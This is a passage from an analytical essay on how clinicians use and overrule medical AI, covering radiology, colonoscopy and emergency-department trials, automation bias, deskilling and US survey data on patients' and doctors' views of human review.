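| Fewer false alarms | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The second setting saves the hospital three times as much, but it may miss more cancers, since software that raises fewer false alarms usually also detects fewer cancers. In MASAI, by contrast, the number of consensus meetings hardly changed, at 2,023 with AI and 1,958 without. The software's output there did not count as a vote on whether to recall a woman, so a mismatch between it and a radiologist's decision could not trigger a meeting.

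### Drafts that need rewriting

Evidence from other kinds of imaging is favourable but less precise. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a systematic review, found that efficiency improved in 22 of the 31 studies that reported on it, stayed the same in seven and got worse in two. This tally gives a small pilot the same weight as a large deployment and doesn't show how many minutes anyone saved. A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues linked AI to less work in interpreting medical images. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the benefits of AI that screens images first or acts as a second reviewer.

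Their own randomised trial, at a hospital in Haifa, was less encouraging. It tested AI-written reports of electrodiagnostic studies, which measure the electrical activity of nerves and muscles. For 100 patients, a system built on language models drafted a report, and a physician revised it. For another 100, physicians wrote the report themselves. Specialists who did not know how a report was produced scored its quality from 0 to 1. Both groups averaged 0.94, while the AI's unrevised drafts averaged 0.70.

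The physicians thought the AI had improved their reports, rating its effect on quality at 4.0 out of 5, but they gave it only 2.0 for efficiency and 1.7 for reducing their workload. They blamed an awkward interface and the lack of a connection to their usual reporting software. Only three physicians answered, so one different score could change these averages considerably, and they disagreed sharply about efficiency. The trial did not compare the time the two groups took.

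The physicians probably spent the time editing the AI's drafts, which they cut from an average of 205 words to 93. Reports written without AI averaged 77. The physicians also removed most of the AI's recommendations, such as a weight-loss programme for every patient with a body mass index over 30. They had to rewrite the drafts even though the AI was usually right about whether something was wrong with the patient's nerves or muscles. It correctly identified 93% of the abnormal studies and 92% of the normal ones.

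If a physician changes almost every draft, *p* is close to 1, and the draft saves time only if *c* + *r* < *m*, meaning that reading and editing it takes less time than writing 77 words from scratch. An experienced specialist who already knows what she wants to write can save very little time this way. A shorter draft in her own style, inside the software she already uses, could reduce both *c* and *r* even if the AI's diagnoses did not improve.

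### When doctors stop opening the tool

Clinicians can leave an optional tool closed if they find it takes more time than it saves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial published in *Nature Medicine* that tested SHAKED, a decision-support system. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one with the tool and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

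Physicians also opened the tool less often as their shifts went on, with the odds falling by 28% for each additional hour on duty. At that rate, a physician who opens it for two in three patients at the start of her shift would open it for about one in three after four hours and one in eight after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but the department may also have become busier as shifts went on, which would have the same effect on a doctor who wasn't tired. Fatigue during a shift is a weaker explanation for the decline over four weeks. Physicians may have lost interest or learned when the tool was worth using. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which gives the second explanation some support.

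Patients spent the same time in both units, 4.9 hours on average. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Even if the difference was real, a patient who is waiting for a blood result or a bed does not leave sooner because a consultation ended early. The average for the unit with the tool also includes the many patients for whom nobody opened it, so it may hide a benefit for the patients for whom someone did.

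Use does not always drop sharply. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot with 28 senior physicians, of whom 18 used the system daily and five stopped using it after trying it. For most of the month, it mainly retrieved documents from the patient's record. Active users averaged only 2.3 conversations a day, so they evidently used it selectively. A month is too short to know whether they would keep using it.

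### Alert fatigue

Doctors could ignore SHAKED by not opening it, but many older decision-support systems interrupted them as they prescribed. These systems used fixed rules to warn about drug interactions, allergies or high doses. Doctors dismissed most of the warnings, many of which were about trivial interactions or combinations that the patient had already taken safely for years. Clinicians who see too many useless warnings develop alert fatigue, which means they stop reading the warnings and then dismiss important ones out of habit.

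The alerts in those systems were often poor, and doctors were right to dismiss them. Each dismissal took a few seconds and didn't benefit the patient, because the prescription was the same as it would have been without the alert. The high override rates are therefore not proof that doctors were stubborn, or that their power to override was protecting patients.

An alert of this kind also replaces no work. Without the system, the doctor would have written the prescription and moved on, so *m* is zero and the alert can only add time. That time is justified only if the alert prevents errors. If an alert takes ten seconds to read and one in 20 improves a prescription, doctors spend 200 seconds reading alerts for each improvement. If one in two does, they spend 20 seconds. Removing bad alerts therefore saves time and gives doctors a reason to read the ones that remain.

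Lång and colleagues write that an earlier generation of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms increased false alarms and costs, and that its use in screening "could not be justified". In the MASAI trial, they showed marks only on examinations with the three highest risk scores, about 30% of the total, partly because they expected more marks to disturb the radiologists' reading.

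## How often clinicians overrule AI, and how often they are right

Doctors dismissed most of the old prescribing alerts, but radiologists accept most alerts from the clot-detection software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied those radiologists in ordinary practice, where a wrong override could harm a patient. They collected 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024, before and after the software was introduced. Only 187 of the radiologists worked after it was introduced, and its results are available for 53,880 scans.

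On average, a radiologist agreed with 84% of the software's alerts and 97% of its "no clot" answers. Counted by scan, the results were:

| Software's answer | Radiologist's diagnosis | Share of scans | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | Clot | 8.9% | 4,810 |
| Clot | No clot | 1.7% | 940 |
| No clot | Clot | 1.6% | 850 |
| No clot | No clot | 87.8% | 47,290 |

Radiologists overruled nearly equal numbers of the software's "clot" and "no clot" results. Their agreement rate is higher for "no clot" because the software gives that result about eight times as often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead conclude from the two agreement rates that radiologists accept "no clot" more readily than "clot".

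A radiologist who was always right could produce the same gap. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so a small number of false alarms makes up a large share of the alerts, while a similar number of missed clots makes up a tiny share of the "no clot" answers. If every signed report was correct, the software found 85% of the clots and raised a false alarm on 2% of the other scans. Errors in the reports would mean the software did better or worse than that, but we can't tell which from agreement rates.

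### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the alerts, while others rejected almost none. Radiologists at the 95th percentile of disagreement rejected about 65% of alerts in the first year, 30% by year two and 50% by year five. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero.

Chance could explain much of this spread, because many radiologists saw few alerts. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month once the software was in use, which implies roughly seven alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting each alert, 53% of those who saw five alerts in a year would reject none, and 11% would reject at least two, a rate of 40% or more. A median of zero therefore does not prove that half the radiologists had stopped disagreeing with the software.

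Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of alerts and male radiologists 18.0%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 27, and the study also compared radiologists in several other ways, so this result needs confirmation in other studies. Neither experience nor time of day had a clear effect.

The software's developer also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the preview image before signing. Radiologists who hovered over the image for about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of their alerts, as did those who hovered for about 45%. Those who hovered for about 26% accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged group ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the most engaged group examined the software's evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, a hospital cannot use override rates to tell which radiologists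 are checking the software, because those who ignore it and those who scrutinise it overrule it equally often.

### Why disagreement fell

In the first year after the software arrived, radiologists rejected about 30% of its alerts. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, in 2% to 3% of cases, they diagnosed a clot when the software had reported none.

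The fall may be a sign of learning, since a radiologist who dismisses an alert and later hears that the patient did have a clot has reason to take the next alert more seriously. It may also be automation bias, if radiologists gradually stopped examining the alerts critically. Both could produce the same override rate. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are false, and a radiologist who used to reject 30 now rejects 12. She may be rejecting exactly the 12 false ones, or she may be rejecting only four of them, dismissing eight real clots and accepting eight that do not exist.

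Radiologists may also have feared blame for dismissing an alert that turned out to be right, which would encourage them to agree with the software whatever they thought of the image. The alerts or the patients may have been different in later years too. If the software flagged a constant share of scans, the fall in rejections should have added about two diagnosed clots per 100 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no change in the rate of diagnosis, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, enough to hide a rise of that size. If there was no rise, neither learning nor automation bias can fully explain the fall in rejections, since both would have led radiologists to diagnose more clots.

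Radiologists also read more of these scans each month, an average of 10.4 after the software was introduced compared with 5.3 before, which might have left less time to question an alert. The increase came mostly from fewer radiologists sharing the work, as the total number of scans rose by only 16%, so the software shouldn't be credited with doubling their productivity. Patients waited about as long as before, 3.7 hours from the order to the diagnosis compared with 3.6.

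Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, which fits the one-year figures of 11.7% before the software and 11.8% after. But 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would easily explain. This is weak evidence against the software, because the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and a much larger share of scans from emergency departments. Mortality is also a poor test of the overrides. Radiologists and software disagreed on only 3.3% of scans, so even if a high proportion of overrides were wrong, overall mortality would change little.

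### What second scans can reveal

If a radiologist's reading differs from the software's, another scan might show which was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the software. Of these, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days.

When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not detected, both found no clot in 54% of second scans, only the radiologist found one in 31%, and both found one in 15%. When the radiologist had dismissed an alert, both found no clot in 65% of second scans and both found one in 31%. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 48 and 26 patients, so a few different results would change them noticeably.

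Clots can disappear or form between scans, so radiologists were not necessarily wrong in 54% of the first group and 31% of the second. A patient diagnosed with a clot normally gets blood thinners, and the clot may be gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of second scans, which doesn't mean that most of the original diagnoses were mistaken. Conversely, a clot on a second scan may have formed after the radiologist correctly dismissed the first alert.

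The patients who had a second scan within the month were also unusual. Fewer than 4% had one, and doctors presumably ordered it mainly for patients who were getting worse or whose first result was in doubt. Even for them, the second scan was not an independent check, because the same software read both scans and any pattern that caused an error the first time could cause one again.

In a better test, specialists would reread a random sample of the roughly 1,800 disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software. They would still make some mistakes, but the hospital could estimate whether more than half of the overrides were right, as they must be for review to reduce the number of errors. Without such a test, the study provides good evidence of how often radiologists overrule the software but very little about whether they are right to do so.

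### Radiologists who discount good advice

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with contextual information that the AI did not have. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not.

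The radiologists made two mistakes in using the AI's predictions. One was giving the predictions too little weight, also called automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist judges from her own reading that a patient has a 20% chance of disease. The AI then returns a result that is 16 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, the chance is now 80%. If she treats the result as only four times as likely with the disease as without it, she arrives at 50%. If she reports disease only above 60%, she will then overrule the AI although the evidence supports it.

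The radiologists also showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues assume in their model, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. The two mistakes can offset each other, because advice that largely repeats what a radiologist has already seen deserves less weight. But they would cancel out only by luck, and the average result suggests they did not.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Their result on contextual information supports Meehl's broken-leg defence of override, since the radiologists made good use of facts the AI lacked. They had trouble using the AI's reading of an image they could see for themselves.

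### Physicians who follow a worthless label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found physicians making the opposite error. They analysed answers from 223 people, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, who said they worked as doctors. Each participant decided whether to give each of 60 fictitious patients an experimental drug for an invented disease, and learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

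The AI's classification had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

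| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, following the AI made its classification look accurate. At the average treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. The first group would do better only because more of its patients got an effective drug. She would leave only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group fared without the drug. Her rating for the "less sensitive" patients, about half of whom she treated, was almost exactly right.

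The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. On average, they treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. Both groups recovered at the same rate, yet the physicians gave the useless drug an average rating of 47 for these patients. Many may have noticed how often treated patients recovered without asking how many would have recovered anyway. That would explain why the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and people also make this error about cause and effect without AI. The AI's label still affected their judgment, because they rated the same drug about 20 points higher for patients labelled "highly sensitive".

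In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how closely a physician followed the classification, so a physician's stated scepticism did not indicate that she would override a bad system.

Deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at the start. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. Doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and in most of medicine that protects patients from doctors' hunches. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate reasonable deference from bias, but argue that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries the physicians had just seen. That seems right for the useless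 drug, though an experiment with an invented disease cannot show how often doctors would make the same mistake with illnesses they understand.

### Too little trust and too much

The results of the two sets of experiments are compatible if clinicians' trust in AI varies, and it is plausible that people give advice less weight when they feel competent. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists were reading X-rays, which is their job, and each could compare the AI's opinion with her own. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had no relevant expertise, and the AI's label was the only information they had about a patient before deciding.

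In a single shift, a clinician may reject a correct alert on an image she feels sure about and accept a false one on an image that puzzles her. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the X-ray experiment, says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, "We're stuck between distrust and dependence." In Radiology Today, he says radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings.

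General advice to trust the AI more, or less, may therefore correct one mistake and encourage the other. Clinicians need to know in which cases the AI is likely to be wrong. A clinician's age is not an obvious guide to which advice they need. In the embolism study, radiologists more than 21 years out of medical school accepted 81% of alerts and those 6 to 10 years out accepted 87%, but the differences between experience groups could easily have arisen by chance. This result does not support the view of Rajiva Gupta, a hospital consultant, who suggests in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that experienced clinicians may dismiss AI and younger ones may accept it uncritically.

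### Does the pair beat the AI alone?

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs to know whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. A hospital that could let the AI decide also needs to know whether doctors using the AI do better than the AI alone, because that shows whether letting doctors overrule it improves the result.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out how often people are right when they overrule AI, though it covers many kinds of task rather than medicine specifically. It combined more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The experiments all predate the current generation of AI, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

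*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes that pessimistic conclusion. It re-analyses all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and argues that the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. The objection is serious because participants who never find out when the AI was wrong cannot learn when to overrule it. But the physicians who treated fictitious patients learned the outcome of every decision, and most still did not realise that the AI's labels were misleading. Feedback is probably necessary for learning, but it may not be enough, especially if clinicians mainly see the outcomes of following the AI.

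A newer meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covers 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Hindustan Times reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the human and the AI working separately, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also reports that the analysis found teams outperforming both less often than expected. It adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other.

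A seven-point gain is substantial for a clinician who would otherwise work alone, but it may not be enough to match a strong AI. Gupta mentions a 2026 *Nature* study in which an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. If using MIRA raised those physicians' accuracy by seven points, they would reach about 85%, still below MIRA alone. This calculation applies an average from one set of studies to a single result from another, so it only illustrates how AI can make clinicians more accurate and still outperform them.

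The tally of teams counts a team as a failure if it does slightly worse than the AI in a small study, even if the difference is due to chance. More than half of the teams did not beat both partners, but human review did not necessarily harm that many. Many may have done about as well as the AI alone. If so, the argument over override would depend on how much time it takes and how serious the remaining errors are.

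*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of how clinicians can work with AI on diagnoses, suggests that poor collaboration may now limit the use of diagnostic AI more than poor accuracy does. Language models performed strongly by themselves, so clinicians could lose a lot by using them badly. However, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found the evidence on clinicians working with language models preliminary, highly uncertain and dependent on context.

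Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either alone, because humans and AI make different errors. This supports keeping clinicians involved, but it is weaker support for giving them a veto, since pooling two diagnoses does not require giving either one the final say. A clinician with a veto has to recognise which diagnosis is wrong, and people made mistakes in doing this in the X-ray and treatment experiments.

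Most of this research also evaluates only the diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams but usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patients' outcomes. In a 2026 Kenyan trial that Gupta cites, AI improved clinicians' diagnoses but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

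### Keeping the skill to disagree

The most direct medical evidence on Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves, but the doctor has to find any adenoma the tool misses.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date of the examination (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after the tool arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the tool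 arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

This drop in adenoma detection is large for three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. According to the review, the patients may have changed, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling.

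The colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. According to Healthcare in Europe, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), also a lower rate than before it was introduced, although it was meant to help them find more. Perhaps the doctors' skill fell so much that the AI only partly made up for it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI. Both may be partly true, and the study cannot separate them.

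Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI, across 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 without it again. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This share correlates with adenoma detection and can be calculated without a laboratory examining the tissue.

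| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the experienced doctors showed no clear benefit. After the AI was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start.

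Most of the rise in the less experienced doctors' rate, from 31.9% originally to 36.3% in the last phase, came from a change in who was doing the colonoscopies rather than from learning. Three of the seven, who had found relatively few polyps from the beginning, performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of patients before AI and 38.8% after it. Pedersen and colleagues' analysis, which allowed for differences between doctors and patients, also found no lasting improvement.

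The Norwegian result makes a decline as large as the Polish one less likely among experienced doctors, but a smaller one is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues estimate that the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. The Polish estimate of 31% lower is outside that range, but much of its own margin of error overlaps with it. The studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian results varied widely between doctors. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second performed only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase.

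Both studies tested doctors with the AI switched off, so neither measured override directly. To overrule the AI, a doctor has to notice its error while it is running and drawing her attention elsewhere on the screen. She might keep her unaided skill and still miss what the AI does not mark. The doctors in both studies had also already learned to perform colonoscopies, the Polish ones over thousands of procedures and the least experienced Norwegians over at least 100. The studies therefore cannot show whether a doctor who trains with AI from her first colonoscopy will acquire the skill needed to overrule it.

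## What clinicians, patients and the public say about override

Patients accept AI far more readily when their doctor has the power to overrule it, though they usually can't tell whether she has kept the skill to do so. In November 2026, the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America published surveys of 5,330 US adults and 1,007 clinicians. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of the adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

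If everyone in the 9% also belongs to the 56%, then 47% of adults would accept the AI's decisions only if a doctor could overrule them. Another 44% did not say they were comfortable even on that condition.

Gallup also asked about two specific tasks, reviewing medical images and choosing medication:

| Arrangement | Comfortable, imaging | Comfortable, medication |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides with AI's help | 52% | 45% |
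| AI decides, doctor can override | 53% | 49% |
| AI decides, no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

The first two rows are almost the same, but the workloads are very different. A doctor who decides with AI's help has to deal with every case, while one who can override the AI's decisions could in principle look at only one in ten. Patients who are equally happy with both would seem to be allowing hospitals to choose the one that saves doctors time.

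That reading depends on what people took "can override" to mean. Many probably pictured a doctor who reviews every decision and lets most stand. If Gallup had described a doctor who never sees nine out of ten cases, the results in the second row might have been closer to those in the third.

### A final review of everything

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey by the non-partisan American polling organisation Pew Research Center, asked about a stricter arrangement. In June 2026, 3,488 US adults were asked whether AI should do each of eight tasks alone, do it only if a human does a final review, or not do it at all. Some were unsure or gave no answer.

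| Task | AI alone | AI with final human review | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
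| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |

A final review means a human looks at every case, so the decision is AI-assisted. For scans, ten times as many people chose this as chose AI alone. Fewer people accepted AI alone in Pew's survey than in Gallup's, partly because Pew's respondents could pick only one answer. Someone comfortable with either arrangement who slightly prefers the one with a doctor counts only towards the second column.

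The first row is the most revealing. Among people who would let AI schedule appointments at all, three in five wanted a human to do a final review. If a receptionist has to check every appointment, the software saves her little work, and a mistake usually leads to a phone call rather than an injury. Fewer than 44% of Americans would probably want this check if it kept them on hold for longer. Respondents probably chose the review because it sounded prudent and Pew mentioned no drawback. The same tendency presumably inflates the 60% for scans, although a review makes far more sense there.

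People also sound more accepting when a question mentions human review. In the same survey, half of respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis, nearly all of them only if a human reviewed it. But when Pew asked how they felt about their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, only 30% were comfortable and 60% were uncomfortable. So at least a fifth of adults must be open to AI diagnosis in general but not comfortable with it in their own care. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) puts the comfortable share at only one in four.

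That is odd, because a doctor who uses AI can still overrule it. Perhaps people don't assume the doctor will check the AI's answers unless they are told so in the question. Or perhaps being "open to" something commits a person to less than being "comfortable with" it, especially when the patient is somebody else. Anyone who quotes Gallup's 56% as the share of Americans who accept medical AI should also quote the 30%.

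### Whether attitudes are changing

Vaidya's *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (2026) describes patients as getting more comfortable with AI decisions. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports the opposite trend, based on a poll of 1,007 people for Ohio State University's medical centre. The share open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, and the share who thought AI made healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%.

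Pew Research Center found little overall change since 2022 in whether people expect AI to improve patients' health. In 2026, 37% expected better outcomes and 36% worse. But the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30 and fell from 33% to 26% among those 65 and over. The three organisations asked different questions, so their results can all be right. But the results make it unsafe to assume that demand for human review will fade as a generation used to AI grows older.

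Home use of AI complicates this further. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 62% use AI to help understand their symptoms before deciding whether to seek medical care. Someone who stays at home because a chatbot called her chest pain harmless has no clinician to overrule it. Her decision was AI-assisted in the terms used for hospitals, because she made it herself, but the person checking the AI was the one who needed the advice. Americans who want a doctor to review an AI's diagnosis in the clinic evidently accept much less oversight when the alternative is an appointment they may not need.

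### A say for the patient

Override gives clinicians a veto over the software's answer, and patients may want a veto too. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 63% of adults want more say over whether AI is used in their care, while 21% are comfortable with the say they have. A doctor can reject the software's answer only after the software has been used, so override does not help patients who did not want it used.

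Patients also need to know that AI is being used before they can object to it or ask for a second look. In the Pew survey, 16% said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Some of the 37% are probably mistaken, since hospitals do not always mention software that reorders a queue or drafts a note. About four in five wanted to know when AI analyses their scans or makes a diagnosis, and more than half wanted to know even when it schedules an appointment.

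*Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, counts eight states that passed laws in 2026 to stop health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. The largest group in Pew's table, 46%, would go further and allow no AI in insurance decisions at all. A law against relying "solely" on AI still allows an employee to approve the software's refusals one after another. California also passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI. Its effect will depend on how much time the facilities give clinicians to exercise that judgement.

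### What clinicians want, and what they think patients want

In a 2026 poll by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% of respondents wanted a physician to have final authority over AI, and 53% named mandatory review as the most important safeguard. Sermo polled its own members, and physicians who join an online network and answer its polls about AI may well differ from those who don't. Its figures therefore deserve less weight than Pew's, which come from what *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) describes as a nationally representative panel of randomly selected people.

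The question probably affected the 99% more than the sampling did. Physicians lose nothing by asking for final authority, and few people in any profession would volunteer to give it up. The 53% is more informative because respondents had to choose among safeguards. If the same physicians answered both questions, at least 46% wanted the final say but ranked some other safeguard above a mandatory review. A physician can want the power to stop the AI without wanting to check everything it does, partly because she knows how long the checking would take.

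Many clinicians also doubt that they will keep the skills to use their authority well. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians expected "deskilling" to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. This figure also needs some caution, because Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to clinicians and has a commercial interest in how they feel about rival tools. The colonoscopy studies are better evidence on whether the worry is justified.

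Clinicians' training lags behind their use of AI. Thompson reports that 89% of the clinicians in the Gallup survey had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 53% had used it to review patients' test results or imaging. Patients who are reassured by a doctor's power to override AI are therefore usually relying on someone who taught herself when to do so. She may have learned this very well, but physicians in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues followed a worthless label, which shows that experience with an AI does not reliably reveal its faults.

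The most widely reported result from the clinicians' survey is that only 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Among patients, 56% said they would be. Thompson reports this as a gap of 20 percentage points, but the patient figure is the share who said they would be comfortable, not the share of clinicians who believed a majority would be.

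If 56% of every clinician's patients were comfortable, as in the country as a whole, every clinician would have a majority of comfortable patients, and perfectly informed clinicians would all have answered yes. But practices differ. If the share of comfortable patients varies between practices around an average of 56%, with a standard deviation of ten points, about 73% of clinicians would have a majority of comfortable patients. On that assumption, clinicians underestimate their patients' comfort by more than the 20 points suggest. If practices differed more, fewer clinicians would have such a majority.

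Such differences are likely, since 55% of upper-income adults in the Pew survey expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. A doctor in a poor district who answered no may therefore have been right about her own patients. The doctors were also predicting how their patients would feel, so the 36% doesn't measure their own comfort with AI, although the headline of Thompson's article suggests it does.

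### A clinician or a better AI?

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers infer from those choices how much each feature counts. This method comes closer to measuring what people would give up to have a doctor involved, which a poll cannot show if it asks only whether they want one.

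Their 3,000 US adults imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a medical facility, a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person then saw six pairs of possible visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits differed in six features, which the researchers varied at random:

- whether a clinician was present during the visit
- how the AI performed, from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist
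- whether the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had approved it
- whether the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, had certified it
- whether the local hospital had certified it
- what the patient knew about the data behind it

Because the features varied independently, the effect of a clinician is the share of visits people chose when a clinician was present minus the share they chose when one was absent, averaged over the other features. The effect was 18.4 percentage points. People choose exactly half of all visits in this design, so they must have picked about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

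For the AI's performance, the comparison is with an AI worse than a general practitioner. An AI as good as a general practitioner added 0.191, one as good as a specialist 0.248, and one better than a specialist 0.325. If each level came up equally often, people chose these shares of visits:

| AI's performance | Share of visits chosen |
|---|---|
| Worse than a general practitioner | 31% |
| About the same as a general practitioner | 50% |
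| About the same as a specialist | 56% |
| Better than a specialist | 63% |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most to patients, more than a clinician's presence or any form of approval. That is true over the full range in the table, but more than half of the 0.325 comes from the first step, from an AI worse than a general practitioner to one as good. A hospital has little reason to buy an AI below that level. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 0.134, less than the 0.184 for having a clinician in the room.

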